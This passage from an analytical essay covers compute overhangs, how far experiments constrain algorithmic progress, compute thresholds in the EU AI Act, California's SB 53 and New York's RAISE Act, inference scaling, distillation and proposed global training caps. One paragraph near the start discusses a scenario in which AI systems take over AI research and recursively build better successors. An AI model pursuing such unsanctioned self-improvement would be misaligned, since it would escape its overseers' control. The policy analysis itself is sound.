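More organisations could also build the system, since it would now take only 1 per cent of the chips. A government that monitored chip sales would have seen nothing unusual. If one developer instead used the whole saving for a single larger run, it would get the effect of 100 times more training compute. At the recent growth rate of fivefold a year, training compute takes nearly three years to increase that much.

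A single idea that cut compute a hundredfold would be exceptional. Even the transformer cut it by less than that at the sizes Gundlach and colleagues tested, though perhaps by more at much larger ones. A method can also reduce the compute needed for training without reducing the compute needed to run the finished system, and then the number of copies would stay the same.

Some restrictions could make an overhang worse. If a government capped the size of training runs but let companies keep buying chips, a later discovery would have more hardware to run on.

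People also use "overhang" for another gap, which a commenter on *Taboo "compute overhang"* describes as the difference between the intelligence people get from the hardware on which they first build human-level AI and the intelligence AI could get from that hardware after improving its own software. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* considers an extreme version, in which AI systems take over AI research and each generation quickly develops a better one without any new chips. Even this would take some time. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* estimates that training a new leading model takes about three months, though a method that needed less compute would shorten that.

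### Do new methods need large experiments?

The usual objection is that researchers find new methods by running experiments, which themselves need a lot of computing power. OpenAI used most of its 2024 compute for experiments. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said the same year that his company's problem was the ban on exporting advanced chips to China, not money. If many methods show their advantage only at large scale, as Gundlach and colleagues found, limits on chips would also slow the search for programs.

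However, the final training run for an important discovery can be cheap. In 2017, Google's researchers trained the larger of their two original transformers in three and a half days on eight chips. A university could have afforded that run, though nobody outside Google knows how many failed attempts came before it. DeepSeek also built a leading reasoning model despite the export ban.

In 2025 Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used data on four AI companies from 2014 to 2024 to estimate how far researchers and computing power can replace each other. Their two models produced opposite results from the same data, depending on how large an experiment has to be. In the first, progress depends on research labour and the total compute for experiments. They estimated that one substitutes easily for the other, so AI researchers could speed up progress a great deal on existing chips. In the second, progress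 depends on how many experiments a company can run at close to the size of the leading AI models, and they estimated that extra labour achieves little without extra compute.

The chips in the example above perform about 3 × 10^27 FLOP in a year, enough for 300,000 experiments of 10^22 FLOP each but only 30 of 10^26. A million AI researchers would have plenty to do if small experiments were enough, but most would be waiting for a turn if they needed very large ones. I think large experiments matter for most methods, which makes a sudden jump on fixed hardware less likely, but a single method that needs only small experiments would be enough to cause one.

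### Three laws that count training compute

Legislators have used training compute to pick out the models that might be dangerous. The figures below come from the texts of the laws.

| Law | Training compute | What the developer must do above it | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 floating-point operations | Test the model, including by attacking it, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft | In force; fines possible since 2 August 2026 |
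| California's SB 53 | More than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations | Publish a report on each new model and report critical safety incidents within 15 days | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | More than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations | Publish a similar report and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

None of these laws bans training a model above its compute threshold. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if it has high-impact capabilities, and officials presume that it has them if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. According to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025), developers can contest the classification. The Commission can also classify a model below the threshold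 as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

The Commission was still at an early stage of enforcement in October 2026. Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reports that the Commission was reviewing answers from more than 30 companies about their safety and security measures. Its requests for information did not mean it had found any company in breach.

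The two American laws add a second test based on revenue. Companies that develop a model above 10^26 operations and took in more than $500 million in the previous year must also publish a safety framework and follow it. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that New York identified large developers by their compute, not their revenue, until the law was rewritten in 2026. The rewritten law sets penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones (New York State Senate, *An Act to amend the general business law*, 2026). A federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, also uses 10^26. The bill's sponsors are rewriting it so that stronger state laws would remain in force, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

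By Epoch AI's estimates, Grok 4 and probably Claude Opus 4 exceed all three figures in the table, while GPT-4 exceeds only the European one. Scher and colleagues estimate about 4 × 10^24 FLOP for DeepSeek's R1 and 5 × 10^24 for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, both below all three.

### A poor measure of danger or a good first filter?

The AI researcher Sara Hooker argued in 2024 that compute predicts risk poorly and that fixed thresholds go out of date. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes her view that such thresholds are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk".

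In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) defend the thresholds as one tool among many. They want regulators to use compute to decide which models to examine more closely, and then to test what those models can do. Nobody can test a model before it exists, but a developer knows roughly how much compute a training run will take before it starts, because it has to reserve the chips. European law relies on this estimate by requiring developers to notify officials within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold.

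R1 is a good test of both positions. DeepSeek trained it with about a fifth of GPT-4's compute, and by the company's figures it solved 79.8 per cent of the problems on the AIME mathematics exam, compared with 9.3 per cent for GPT-4o, a successor to GPT-4. A European official who went by compute alone would have examined GPT-4 and ignored R1. GPT-5 also probably used less training compute than the weaker GPT-4.5. These cases support Hooker, because they show that a model trained with more compute is not always more capable.

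They are less damaging to a filter that only has to catch most of the leading models. But missing a dangerous model is more serious than catching a harmless one, because possibly nobody outside the company tests the dangerous model, whereas the harmless one only gets some unnecessary testing by its developer. Europe can correct such a miss by designating the model, but the definitions in California and New York have no exception for a capable model below 10^26. California's legislators acknowledged in SB 53 that smaller companies' models may pose catastrophic risks in future and need further legislation.

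A fixed threshold also covers more models over time. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projects that 165 models will exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and 81 will exceed 10^26. Officials could then spend much of their time on models no longer near the frontier, while better methods produce dangerous models below the threshold. Raising the threshold would reduce the first problem but worsen the second.

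Heim and Koessler suggest studying "effective compute", which adjusts the compute count for better algorithms. The idea is sound, but estimates of algorithmic progress range from about 2-fold to 50-fold a year. Over three years, the adjustment could be from 8-fold to 125,000-fold, which is far too uncertain to write into a law. Legislators have instead left the compute threshold open to revision. The European Commission must amend the EU's threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, and a Californian agency must review the state's definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027.

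#### Computation after training

The laws also don't count the compute a model uses when it runs. *Beyond Training* (2026) gives a hypothetical case in which a system reaches the same ability with 10^24 FLOP of training instead of 10^26 by reasoning for longer and making many attempts. There is evidence that more compute at run time improves results, but not that it can replace that much training. The model that Brown and colleagues tested fixed more than three times as many software faults with 250 attempts as with one, without any more training. Astra's large improvement on ARC-AGI-3 came from a different harness, which no threshold counts either.

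Extra attempts can't replace training indefinitely. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) doubts that a model at GPT-4's level could make good use of 100,000 times as much running compute without much more research. It also points out that a threshold including running compute would depend on how people use a model as well as on the model itself. A developer can state a model's training compute once, but each customer may run the model differently.

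#### Copying a large model

Distillation is harder to regulate with compute thresholds. In January 2025 DeepSeek took a model with 32 billion weights from Alibaba, another Chinese company, and trained it on about 800,000 examples, most of which came from R1. The resulting model solved 72.6 per cent of the AIME problems. With reinforcement learning instead of these examples, the same Alibaba model solved only 47 per cent. Alibaba's original training had taken about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP, and training on the examples added very little, so the total stayed far below every legal threshold.

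The version of the RAISE Act that New York's governor signed in December 2025 covered models distilled from a frontier model at a cost of more than $5 million. The rewritten law has no such clause. Like SB 53, it counts the compute used for a model's original training and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, but not the compute used to train a separate model that supplied training examples. The European guidelines do count that compute, at least when officials decide whether a distilled model is general-purpose.

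Copying weakens the case for a first filter less than R1 does, because someone has to train the large model first. If that model crosses the threshold, its developer has to report on its risks before anyone outside can copy it. The law then provides warning of a new ability but does little to control its spread.

### A cap on training worldwide

A treaty that bans training above a set amount of compute needs compute to be a much better measure, because compute alone then decides what is banned, with no later test of ability. Proposed caps vary widely. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) lists four proposals, with caps of 10^24, 10^25, 10^27 and 10^27 FLOP.

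The lowest threshold comes from Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They want a coalition led by the United States and China to prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP, and to approve and monitor runs between 10^22 and 10^24. They admit that nobody knows what scale of training is dangerous, and chose a low threshold because one set too high could be disastrous. The prohibition would apply to new training, so people could keep using existing models. The proposal has no legal force, and Scher and colleagues say the political will for it does not yet exist.

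The coalition would also ban chip clusters more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s outside monitored buildings. An H100 performs about 10^15 FLOP/s, and training typically achieves perhaps 40 per cent of that. At this rate, a hidden cluster of 16 would take about 18 days to reach the monitoring threshold of 10^22 FLOP and five years to reach the cap of 10^24.

Better training methods would undermine this arrangement. If training became three times more efficient every year, then in six years those 16 chips could match a training run that takes 10^24 FLOP today, and do it in under three days. The cap might slow this progress, because many improvements depend on large experiments that it would forbid. The slowdown could be considerable, since better methods have helped small training runs much less than large ones.

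Scher and colleagues would also restrict research on AI algorithms, since models could otherwise become more capable without exceeding the compute cap. This restriction would be much harder to enforce than a limit on hardware. Inspectors can count chips in a building, but to find forbidden research they would need sources such as interviews and whistleblowers.
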